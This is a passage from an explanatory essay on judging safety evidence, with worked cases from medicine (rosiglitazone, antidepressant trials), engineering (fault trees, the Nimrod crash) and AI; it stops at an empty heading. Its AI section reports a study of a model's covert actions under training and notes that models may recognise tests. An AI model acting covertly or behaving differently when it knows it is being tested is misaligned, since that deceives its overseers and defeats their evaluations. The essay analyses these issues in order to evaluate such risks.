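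The multiplier of 1.96 is right if the analyst knows how much the true effects vary. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains that statisticians usually use a somewhat larger multiplier because they have to estimate this variation. Here, that would widen the prediction interval to about ± 0.42.

*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses 22 studies of exercise programmes for people with heart failure as an example. On a 105-point scale, the programmes improved quality of life by 7.4 points on average, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 10.3. The prediction interval runs from an improvement of 20 points to a worsening of 5. Siemens and colleagues treated a change of five points as large enough to matter to patients. They estimated that the true benefit would be at least that large in 65% of comparable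 studies, and that patients would get worse by at least that much in under 3%.

Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that few researchers report prediction intervals, and that leaving them out can make readers overconfident. They also warn against trusting any single interval too much. A 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many meta-analyses. When a meta-analysis includes few studies, the interval usually covers nearly all the true effects but sometimes covers far fewer.

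The interval also applies only to settings like those in the analysis. If all 25 hospitals used the pump on adults, the ± 0.40 reflects only how much adult wards differ from each other. Children's wards could differ from adult wards by much more.

### Carrying a finding to a new setting

To use a finding outside its scope, an assessor needs an argument with roughly these premises:

1. The finding is correct within its own scope. Sound methods and independent repetition support this premise, and they are what most reviews of evidence examine.
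2. The system in the new setting is the one that investigators tested, or the changes don't affect the result. A list of changes helps, but repeating the tests on the new version is better.
3. The assessor knows which features of the setting affected the result. Support can come from an understanding of the mechanism, or from trials that varied those features deliberately. This is usually the hardest premise to justify, because nobody can list the features they haven't thought of.
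4. Those features are within the tested range in the new setting. Someone has to measure the new setting to establish this. The Ariane 5 engineers had the new trajectory but didn't compare it with the software's limits.
5. The measured outcome changes along with the outcome in the verdict. After CAST, a correlation between them is poor support. Much better support comes from trials in which treatments that improved the surrogate also improved what patients care about.
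6. None of this will change while the verdict is in force. Assessors can't prove this in advance, but they can monitor the system and decide beforehand what would make them withdraw the verdict, as the panel did when the covid variants changed.

The argument is conjunctive, so the doubts add up. Six premises at 95% guarantee only 70% confidence that all of them hold.

If the important features do differ, the assessor can sometimes correct for them. Suppose the pump makes 1 dosing error per 1,000 infusions with thin drugs and 5 per 1,000 with thick ones. On the trial ward, 10% of infusions used thick drugs, so the overall rate was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 per 1,000. On a ward where 60% of infusions use thick drugs, it would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4. In general:

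$$\text{rate in the new setting} = \sum_z (\text{share of type } z \text{ in the new setting}) \times (\text{measured rate for type } z)$$

The correction requires data on every type of use that occurs in the new setting. If the trial ward had used no thick drugs, there would be nothing to put in place of the 5, however much data there was on thin drugs.

### AI models in a new version, toolset or language

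An AI developer can release a system that differs in several ways from the one it tested. A company might test a model in English through a chat window, then deploy an updated version that works in twenty languages and can send email.

In a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in tests. The 0.4% applies to one trained model in one set of tests, so a broader verdict can depend heavily on other premises. Suppose a company cites it to support a verdict on a later assistant with access to customers' bank accounts. The later model has had different training, so the company would have to repeat the tests on it. Access to money makes new kinds of covert action possible, which tests without that access can't measure. The rate also doesn't measure harm, because one hidden payment may matter more than a hundred small omissions. And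 if the model can recognise tests, real use differs from testing in a way that is hard to correct for.

The study's two figures give a sense of the stakes. Suppose the training works as well as it did in the tests for most uses of the new assistant, but has no effect on the rest, where the rate stays at 13%:

| Share of use where the training has no effect | Overall rate of covert actions |
|---|---|
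| 0% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 6.7% |

To establish that the overall rate is below 1%, the company would have to show that the training works in at least 95% of actual use. The true rate could be lower than in the table if the training had a partial effect elsewhere, or higher if new tools gave the model more opportunities.

The overall rate can also hide where the problem is. If people use the assistant equally in twenty languages and the training fails in one, the average is the 1.0% in the second row, but speakers of that language get an assistant that acts covertly 13% of the time. Separate results for each language would show this. The company could also use the variation between languages to calculate a prediction interval for an untested language, but if the tested languages were all European, the interval would be a poor guide to the rate in Yoruba.

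Testing each dimension separately can miss unsafe combinations. A model may behave well in Hindi without a web browser and in English with one, but badly in Hindi with a browser. Three versions, five toolsets and twenty languages make 300 combinations. If the model is unsafe in only one of them, a developer who tests 30 at random has a 90% chance of missing it.

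## Studies that found no harm

A developer who tests those 30 combinations and misses the unsafe one can truthfully report that testing found no problem. Investigators in many drug trials similarly report that they found no significant harm. Such a report can be correct even when the drug is harmful, because the trial may have been too small to detect the harm.

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A result that misses this threshold is a null result. A study's power is its probability of producing a significant result if a real effect of a stated size exists. *Replication of null results* points out that a study with 80% power will miss a real effect of that size 20% of the time, and that a null result becomes more ambiguous as power falls. Yet according to *Why and how we should join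 the shift from significance testing*, about half of published papers across several fields treat a non-significant result as showing no effect.

Power and the false-positive rate determine how strongly a null result supports safety. Suppose the old infusion pump harms 1% of patients, and the committee wants to know whether the new one is no worse or harms 2%. Let α be the probability of a significant result if the new pump is no worse. A null result then has probability 1 − α if the pump is no worse and 1 − power if it doubles the harm, so its likelihood ratio in favour of "no worse" is:

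$$\frac{1 - \alpha}{1 - \text{power}}$$

The table uses a false-positive rate of 5% and starts the committee at 50% confidence. The numbers of patients are approximate.

| Power | Patients on each pump | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 370 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 50% | 1,130 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 90% | 3,100 | 9.5 | 90% |

A null result from the smallest trial is very weak evidence of safety. Five such results have a combined likelihood ratio of only 2.4, even if the trials share no blind spot, and it would take about thirteen to match one null result from the largest trial.

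Power also depends on the size of the harm. The trial with 3,100 patients on each pump has 90% power to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, but only about 20% power to detect a rise from 1% to 1.3%. Its null result is good evidence that the new pump doesn't double the rate of harm, but very weak evidence that it doesn't raise it by 30%.

*Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* argues that nobody should take a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, whatever the study's power, without comparing how probable the finding is under each hypothesis. In the largest pump trial, the ratio of 9.5 applies when the committee knows only that the result was null. If the two pumps did equally well, the data favour "no worse" over "twice as bad" by about 190 to 1. If the new pump did worse with a p-value of 0.06, the result is still null, but the data favour "twice as bad" by about 2 to 1.

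### When nobody comes to harm

Sometimes a study records no harmful events at all. If each patient has probability $p$ of being harmed, the chance that $n$ patients all escape is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The committee's ward trial, in which none of 400 adults came to harm, therefore puts the upper bound on the rate of harm at 3/400, or about 1 in 133. A hospital that used the pump on 10,000 adults a year could harm 75 of them without contradicting the trial.

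A trial of 300 people with no events gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the event rate. Ten such trials include 3,000 people, which lowers the bound to 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, each trial would have a 74% chance of recording no events, but all ten would do so only 5% of the time. At a true rate of 1 in 3,000, all ten would record no events 37% of the time, so the trials are weak evidence against harms that rare.

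Patients can be added up across trials only if the trials are comparable in scope, including how long they lasted. If the harm takes six months to appear and only two of the ten trials lasted that long, only the 600 people in those two trials count, and the upper bound on the risk rises to 1 in 200.

The rule is also of little use for a harm that also occurs without the drug. Some people with diabetes will have heart attacks whatever drug they take, so investigators have to compare two groups, which requires many more patients.

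### Counting votes

A reviewer may combine such comparisons by vote counting, which means sorting the studies by whether they found a significant effect and accepting the result of the largest category. Coryn and Hobson (2013) explain in *Lecture 9* that this method treats each non-significant result as evidence that the effect is absent, when the study may just have had too little power to detect one.

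Suppose ten trials of a drug each have 20% power to detect harm, and two find significant harm while eight do not. On average, a harmful drug would produce two significant results and a harmless one 0.5. Each significant result favours harm by 0.20/0.05, or 4 to 1, and each null result favours safety by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Multiplied together, the ten results favour harm by about 4 to 1, even though eight of them are null.

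More studies can make vote counting worse. Hedges and Olkin showed this in *Vote counting methods in research synthesis* (1980). As studies accumulate, the share with significant results settles near their power. If power is 20%, about a fifth of the studies will be significant, and the more studies there are, the less likely it is that a majority will be. In the limit, as Viechtbauer (2016) summarises it, the method fails to find a true effect. A meta-analysis, which pools the estimates themselves, improves with every study:

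| Studies, each with 20% power | Chance that most are significant | Chance that the pooled estimate is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 6% | 71% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 99% |

The last column assumes that the true effect is the same in every study and that none of them is biased.

### The rosiglitazone dispute

Rosiglitazone (Avandia), a drug for type 2 diabetes, came on the market in 1999. Regulators approved it because it lowers blood sugar, and the early trials were too small to show its effect on the heart. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) pooled 42 trials with almost 28,000 patients. There were 86 heart attacks in the rosiglitazone groups and 72 in the smaller control groups. The pooled odds ratio was 1.43 for heart attack (95% interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for death from cardiovascular causes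 (0.98 to 2.74).

Hardly any of these trials could have revealed the problem alone. Apart from the two largest, they averaged about 460 patients each, so at the overall heart attack rate, a typical trial would have had two or three heart attacks. Even if there were three and all were in patients on rosiglitazone, that would happen by chance one time in eight in a trial with equal groups. Counting the trials that found statistically significant harm against those that didn't would therefore have made the drug look safe by a wide margin.

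The pooled result was fragile, though. Most of the trials had no central check on what counted as a heart attack, and Nissen and Wolski had only summaries, not patients' records. They warned that small changes in how events were classified could affect the odds ratios. By a rough calculation from their figures, the confidence interval would have included no difference if three of the 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone had turned out to be something else.

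Diamond, Bax and Kaul criticised the analysis within months in *Uncertain Effects of Rosiglitazone on the Risk for Myocardial Infarction* (2007). According to HealthDay's *Researchers Fault Recent Meta-Analysis on Rosiglitazone*, they objected that Nissen and Wolski had left out some relevant studies and had not tested whether their conclusions depended on their choice of methods. Other methods gave lower odds ratios.

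Analysts disagreed about how to handle trials in which nobody had a heart attack. An odds ratio for such a trial is zero divided by zero, so Nissen and Wolski had to drop six trials that recorded no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, included 12 such trials by using the difference in risk instead of the odds ratio. The rise in heart attacks then just missed significance (p = 0.06). But when they kept the odds ratio and used only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the groups, the evidence of harm became stronger (p = 0.01 for heart attacks and 0.03 for cardiovascular deaths). Both choices are reasonable. Friedrich and colleagues noted that almost all the estimates pointed towards harm, and this seems more informative than which estimates were significant at the 5% level.

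Some critics were tempted to add up all the patients as if they had been in one big trial. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, showed that this reverses the result, with heart attacks in 0.55% of patients on rosiglitazone and 0.59% of the others. An invented example with two trials shows how that can happen:

| | Rosiglitazone | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Short trial | 4 of 2,000 (0.2%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
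| Long trial | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 30 of 2,000 (1.5%) |
| Added together | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) | 31 of 3,000 (1.0%) |

The drug does worse in both trials but better when their results are added together, because most of the patients taking it were in the short trial, where few people had time to have a heart attack. Many of the real trials were also short and had far more patients on rosiglitazone than on the alternative. A proper meta-analysis avoids this error by comparing patients only with others in the same trial.

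### RECORD and the regulator

A large trial of cardiovascular outcomes was already under way. European regulators had asked for it in 2000, according to *Thiazolidinediones*. In this trial, called RECORD, investigators assigned 4,447 patients who were already taking one standard diabetes drug to add either rosiglitazone or a second standard drug. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2009), in *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy*, reported the results after an average of 5.5 years:

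| Outcome | Hazard ratio for rosiglitazone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission or death from cardiovascular causes | 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.16 |
| Heart attack | 1.14 | 0.80 to 1.63 |
| Heart failure causing admission or death | 2.10 | 1.35 to 3.27 |

RECORD's main result looked reassuring, but it combined many kinds of event, including heart failure, which was twice as common on rosiglitazone. For heart attacks, RECORD found a null result that was compatible with earlier evidence of harm. The confidence interval for its hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events happen over time, included both no effect and the 43% rise that Nissen and Wolski had estimated. Home and colleagues called the heart attack data inconclusive.

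In September 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided to restrict rosiglitazone mainly to patients who were already doing well on it or had not been helped by other drugs (FDA, 2011). Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told The Hospitalist that the sign of increased risk "has not been completely refuted by any evidence". The FDA's advisers had worried that investigators in the RECORD trial had missed events. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking which drug, which can affect what they report. So the FDA required the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, to pay for an independent review of the trial's records.

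*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) found eight more patients with heart attacks, and the hazard ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.59. Later that year the FDA announced it would lift the restrictions. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes Woodcock as saying "our level of concern is considerably reduced". When the FDA (2015) ended the last special requirements, it said again that the data had not shown a higher risk of heart attack than with the standard drugs.

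The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 because nobody had refuted the risk. When it relaxed the restrictions in 2013, its reason was that the risk had not been demonstrated. Both descriptions fit the RECORD data equally well in both years, since the interval for heart attacks had barely changed. The review gave the FDA a good reason to trust the trial's counts more, but it could not make the trial larger. One FDA official, Thomas Marciniak, still considered the data completely unreliable, and according to a 2013 report on an NEJM blog, all sides agreed that a trial with this design could never give definitive assurance.

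GlaxoSmithKline later shared patients' records from many of its trials. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, analysed 33 trials with 21,156 patients. They could compare the records with the published summaries for 29 trials, and the records contained more heart attacks in 26 of them. The odds ratio was 1.17 for heart attacks (0.92 to 1.51) and 1.54 for heart failure (1.14 to 2.09). The evidence that rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart failure is now strong. A modest rise in heart attacks remains plausible, but 13 years of further work did not settle the question.

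### Showing that any harm is small

An ordinary significance test assumes no harm and checks whether the data contradict that assumption, which data from small or careless studies seldom do. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, stresses that a p-value from such a test can be evidence against "no effect" but never for it.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new treatment is worse by at least a chosen margin. Investigators may claim non-inferiority only if the data rule this out, which in practice means that the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the safe side of the margin. An equivalence test sets a margin in each direction, and the whole interval has to lie between the two. Under either test, a trial that is too small fails to show safety, because its interval is too wide.

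RECORD used a non-inferiority margin of 1.20 for its main outcome, and rosiglitazone met it because the upper end of the confidence interval was 1.16. Rosiglitazone would not have met the same margin for heart attacks, where the interval reached 1.63.

The margin is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. In RECORD's control group, 14.5% of patients had a main-outcome event, so a margin of 1.20 allows for almost 3 more patients in every 100 to have one over five and a half years. Some doctors would find that too many. Investigators should choose the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they can pick one just above the upper end of the confidence interval.

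Strict margins are expensive. If the two groups are the same size and the treatment really makes no difference, the number of events that a trial needs for a 90% chance of passing is roughly:

$$\text{events} \approx \frac{4\,(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{(\ln M)^2} \approx \frac{42}{(\ln M)^2}$$

$M$ is the margin as a hazard ratio, 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 1.28 from the 90% power.

| Margin | Events needed |
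|---|---|
| 2.0 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 260 |
| 1.2 | 1,260 |
| 1.1 | 4,600 |

The RECORD trial originally counted 120 patients with heart attacks. With so few, it had only about a one-in-six chance of ruling out a 20% rise in heart attacks, even if rosiglitazone had no effect on them. AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk* recounts that makers of new diabetes drugs had to run large cardiovascular safety trials after the rosiglitazone dispute.

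Passing a non-inferiority test is weaker evidence of safety when the trial is sloppy. If many patients stop taking the new drug, or switch to the other one, the groups become more alike and the new drug is more likely to pass. Margins can also accumulate. Suppose drug B passes against drug A, C against B, and D against C, each with a margin of 1.2. Each verdict may be sound, but together they allow D to be 1.2³, or 1.73, times as harmful as A.

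### A null result about AI and laboratory work

AI companies want to know whether their models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

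Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. They calculated afterwards that, because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. With a 5% false-positive rate, the null result is about 1.5 times as likely if the models had no effect as if they doubled the odds, and about 3.5 times as likely as if they tripled them. The trial therefore does not show that the models gave no help.

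Results on the separate tasks suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including 69% against 55% at growing cells (p = 0.059), and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. None of the differences in task success was significant among all participants, so a count of significant results would show no effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

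The upper end of that interval is the most useful number for a safety verdict. A developer can say that AI is unlikely to help by more than a factor of about 2.6 on a typical task, and then argue about whether that much help would be acceptable. Even that claim covers only novices using models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than today's. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. On computer-based biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

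## Evidence and hazards that are missing

Assessors can weigh the weak null result on AI and laboratory work only because Hong and colleagues published it. A verdict can fit every report in the file and still be wrong because of what is missing from the file.

None of the committee's four reports covers the infusion pump's battery. Perhaps the manufacturer tested it, saw it fail, and didn't send the hospital the result. Perhaps everyone knows batteries run down, but nobody has tested this one. Or perhaps nobody has thought of the battery. The reports are the same in every case. The committee can demand a hidden result or order a missing test, but it can't do either about a hazard nobody has thought of.

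### Antidepressant trials that journals never printed

Drug companies must register with the FDA any trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug in the United States, state in advance how they will analyse it, and later submit the results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files to find out what was missing from medical journals. They took 74 short-term trials that compared 12 antidepressants with placebo in a total of 12,564 patients, and searched the literature for an article on each. When they found none, they asked the manufacturer.

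| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 51% were positive.

In 11 of the articles, the planned main outcome was not statistically significant, and another result was presented as if it were the main one. Nine of the 11 left out the planned outcome altogether. The articles would give a false impression even without this misreporting. The other 40 all matched the FDA's conclusions, and 37 of them (over 92%) were positive.

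Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between drug and placebo in units of the standard deviation. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The average was 0.37 in the FDA's data for the published trials alone. So selective publication accounted for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the way the articles reported the trials accounted for roughly 0.04.

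When Turner and colleagues pooled all the trials for each of the 12 drugs, every drug still beat placebo, so the literature was right that the drugs worked but exaggerated how well. An exaggerated benefit can still distort a safety verdict, because doctors accept side effects in exchange for the benefit. Turner and colleagues counted as unpublished some trials that had appeared only in articles covering several trials at once. They also couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

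### How accurate papers give a wrong total

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. In his worst case, as described in *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009), journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' drawers.

The bias also affects estimates of treatments that work. Suppose a new pump prevents 2 dosing errors per 1,000 infusions, and many hospitals measure this with a standard error of 1.5. Only estimates above about 2.9 are statistically significant, which happens 27% of the time. If journals publish only the significant estimates, the published average is 3.85, nearly double the true benefit, even though every hospital reported its data correctly. Pooling 25 published estimates gives an interval of about 3.3 to 4.4, which excludes the true benefit of 2.

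Selection does the same to pass-or-fail tests. Suppose a safe pump passes a certain test 70% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and a failure has one of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The manufacturer sends the committee five true reports of passes. If it also has $k$ failures that it kept back, the full set of results has a likelihood ratio of:

$$1.75^5 \times 0.5^k \approx 16 \times 0.5^k$$

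If the manufacturer reported every test, the evidence favours safety by 16 to 1. If it hid four failures, the full results favour neither verdict, and if it hid five, they favour "unsafe" by 2 to 1. As with repeated attempts at a single test, the committee has to know how many tests the manufacturer ran.

### What registration and corrections can repair

A complete register supplies that number. Kay Dickersin, who directed a clinical trials centre at Johns Hopkins, warned in 2008 that the public register ClinicalTrials.gov was incomplete, Paddock reported for Medical News Today.

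Even a complete list of trials is not enough to correct the published record. A reader who knew that 74 antidepressant trials existed, and that journals had published 51, of which 48 looked positive, might assume that all 23 missing trials had failed. That reader would still count 65% of the trials as positive, well above the 51% that the FDA judged positive. The remaining gap comes from the 11 articles that changed the main outcome. A reader needs the original analysis plans to find those articles and the trial results to correct them. The FDA had both, and its registration system prevented companies from choosing outcomes after the fact in what they told the regulator, but not in what they told doctors.

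Without a register, analysts can look for signs of selection in the papers. If the pump prevented 3.85 errors, about 7 of 25 studies that noisy should have missed significance. Finding none is suspicious, and an analyst who assumes that journals print only significant results can recover the true benefit of 2. But the answer depends on that assumption, and companies may also withhold results for other reasons, such as an embarrassing side effect. With five studies instead of 25, there would be too little data to detect selection. Turner and colleagues wrote that many tests for selective reporting existed in 2008, but none was known to detect bias or rule it out reliably.

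### Tests nobody ran

If nobody ran a test, there are no results to recover. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) mention in *Facts vs. Fears* that engineers typically didn't calculate the probability that a new dam would fail, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir was first filled. The Ariane 5 engineers likewise never tested their guidance software on the new rocket's flight path.

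The meaning of a missing test depends on why it is missing. If the manufacturer skipped it only because of cost, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either way. But suppose manufacturers skip the battery test 10% of the time when the battery is sound and 50% of the time when it is bad, because their engineers suspect a problem. A missing test then favours a bad battery by 5 to 1. A committee may therefore learn something useful by asking why a test is missing.

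### Branches missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk from nuclear reactors and waste stores, so it matters whether readers notice when part of a tree is missing. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in experiments published in 1978, which they describe again in *Facts vs. Fears*.

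The experimenters showed students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups each saw a version with three of the six branches removed. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Anyone who noticed the missing branches would have added their share to "other". The experimenters later repeated part of the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

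| | Students, first pruned tree | Students, second pruned tree | Mechanics, first pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches removed | Starting, ignition, mischief | Battery, fuel, engine | Starting, ignition, mischief |
| "Other" on the full tree | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| What "other" should have become | 47% | 61% | 44% |
| What it became | 14% | 23% | 22% |

The third row comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records, so the experiment measures consistency between groups rather than accuracy. A student who fixed every cause listed on the first pruned tree would expect 14% of failures to remain, but the full-tree group's estimates imply that 47% would, over three times as many.

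Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", while the students who saw the same tree moved 16% of it. There were only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

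A follow-up study matters more for safety verdicts. People who saw a fault tree with some causes removed judged that a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason, including causes not shown.

Slovic and colleagues explain these results by availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A cause listed on the page is easier to imagine than a missing one. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations, ambiguity and the credibility of the tree. The credibility explanation would make the students look more sensible, because the instructions called the listed branches the "major" deficiencies, and a student could reasonably have inferred that anything left out was minor. A hospital committee makes the same inference when it trusts an analyst's list. The inference is only as reliable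 as the analyst's search, and the committee can't tell from the list how thorough that search was.

A finished list of hazards can also make a weak claim look strong. The claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" becomes easier to establish as the list gets shorter, and an analyst who identified no hazards could make it without doing any further work. Some kinds of hazard are especially easy to leave out. Slovic and colleagues mention operators' mistakes, damage that builds up slowly, and ways that one part of a system can disable another. For instance, the designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. People's reactions to a safety measure are also easy to leave out. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged building on flood plains, and average yearly losses went up.

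### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

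The Ministry of Defence already had several assessments of the Nimrod aircraft. In 1998, an airworthiness review team had warned of low staffing and declining experience. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a ministry team produced a safety case for the aircraft. BAE Systems did the first two phases and the ministry team did the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

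The analysts had identified the fire hazard from the hot pipe and numbered it H73. But BAE left it "Open" and "Unclassified", with no proper assessment, as an extract from the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* recounts. BAE left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Nimrod is therefore mainly a case of unfinished analysis, which left the safety case with many open routes to disaster when one is enough to defeat a safety claim.

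Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but the aircraft and its use had changed over that time. Engineers had introduced design flaws in 1969, 1979 and 1989, and by the early 2000s the aircraft were old and the RAF was using them much more heavily. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people had come to regard as normal.

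The analysts assumed that the Nimrod was safe, and this determined what they looked for. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) compares such work to archaeology, because analysts dig up decades-old design documents to show that the aircraft complied with requirements. An aircraft with a dangerous flaw would have left much the same documents as a sound one, so finding them was almost no evidence of safety (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base, who were the most likely to know about leaks, took no part, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. Officials accepted it as complete during a PowerPoint presentation. Anyone who already believed the aircraft was safe would have seen an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

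The review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports BAE's reply that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". The criticism of the safety case holds whatever caused the fire, because nobody could justify calling the aircraft safe with 40% of its hazards unresolved.

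### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage it. People asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and they will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Engineers already want to believe that they have built something safe. In her view, safety specialists add value by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

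Haddon-Cave came to a similar conclusion, calling military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" and agreed with two York University researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled rather than that the system is safe. But he also called safety cases invaluable when used properly and recommended keeping them.

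Nimrod supports Leveson's argument only in part. The analysts did the kind of work she recommends by listing ways the aircraft could catch fire, but then left them unresolved. A team that shared their belief that the aircraft was safe anyway might have done no better after four years of hazard analysis. Still, when a document has to conclude that a system is safe, its writers have a reason to give too little attention to evidence against that conclusion.

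### Searching for reasons the claim is false

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern and try to counter it within the safety case. They ask the people writing the case to search for defeaters, which are reasons that a claim might be false or that the argument for it might fail. An undercutting defeater shows that evidence supports the claim less well than it seemed to. For the pump, the switch to version 3.2 of the code after the review would be an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as an overdose at another hospital that uses version 3.2.

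The authors must then answer each defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. They may leave a doubt unresolved only if they have examined it and decided to accept it. By that standard, the Nimrod safety case failed on the day of the handover, because nobody had examined H73 properly.

They can also write a countercase, a full argument for the opposite conclusion. The hospital committee could argue that the pump will injure someone within a year. To make that convincing, it would have to say who gets hurt and how, and it would soon think of the nurse who types 50 instead of 5.

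Barrett and colleagues think that AI developers have unavoidable blind spots about their own systems, so they want outsiders to examine the safety case too, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. Since a determined critic can raise doubts forever, they also propose prioritizing doubts by how much each would lower confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve.

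Two separate teams can even provide a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards for the pump and the other lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, so it seems to find about two thirds of hazards, and its 20 suggest a total of about 30. In general:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

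Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of hazards on both. Together the teams listed 25 hazards, so about 5 are missing. The estimate assumes the teams find hazards independently. If both find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did with faults, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.

### Evidence that these remedies work

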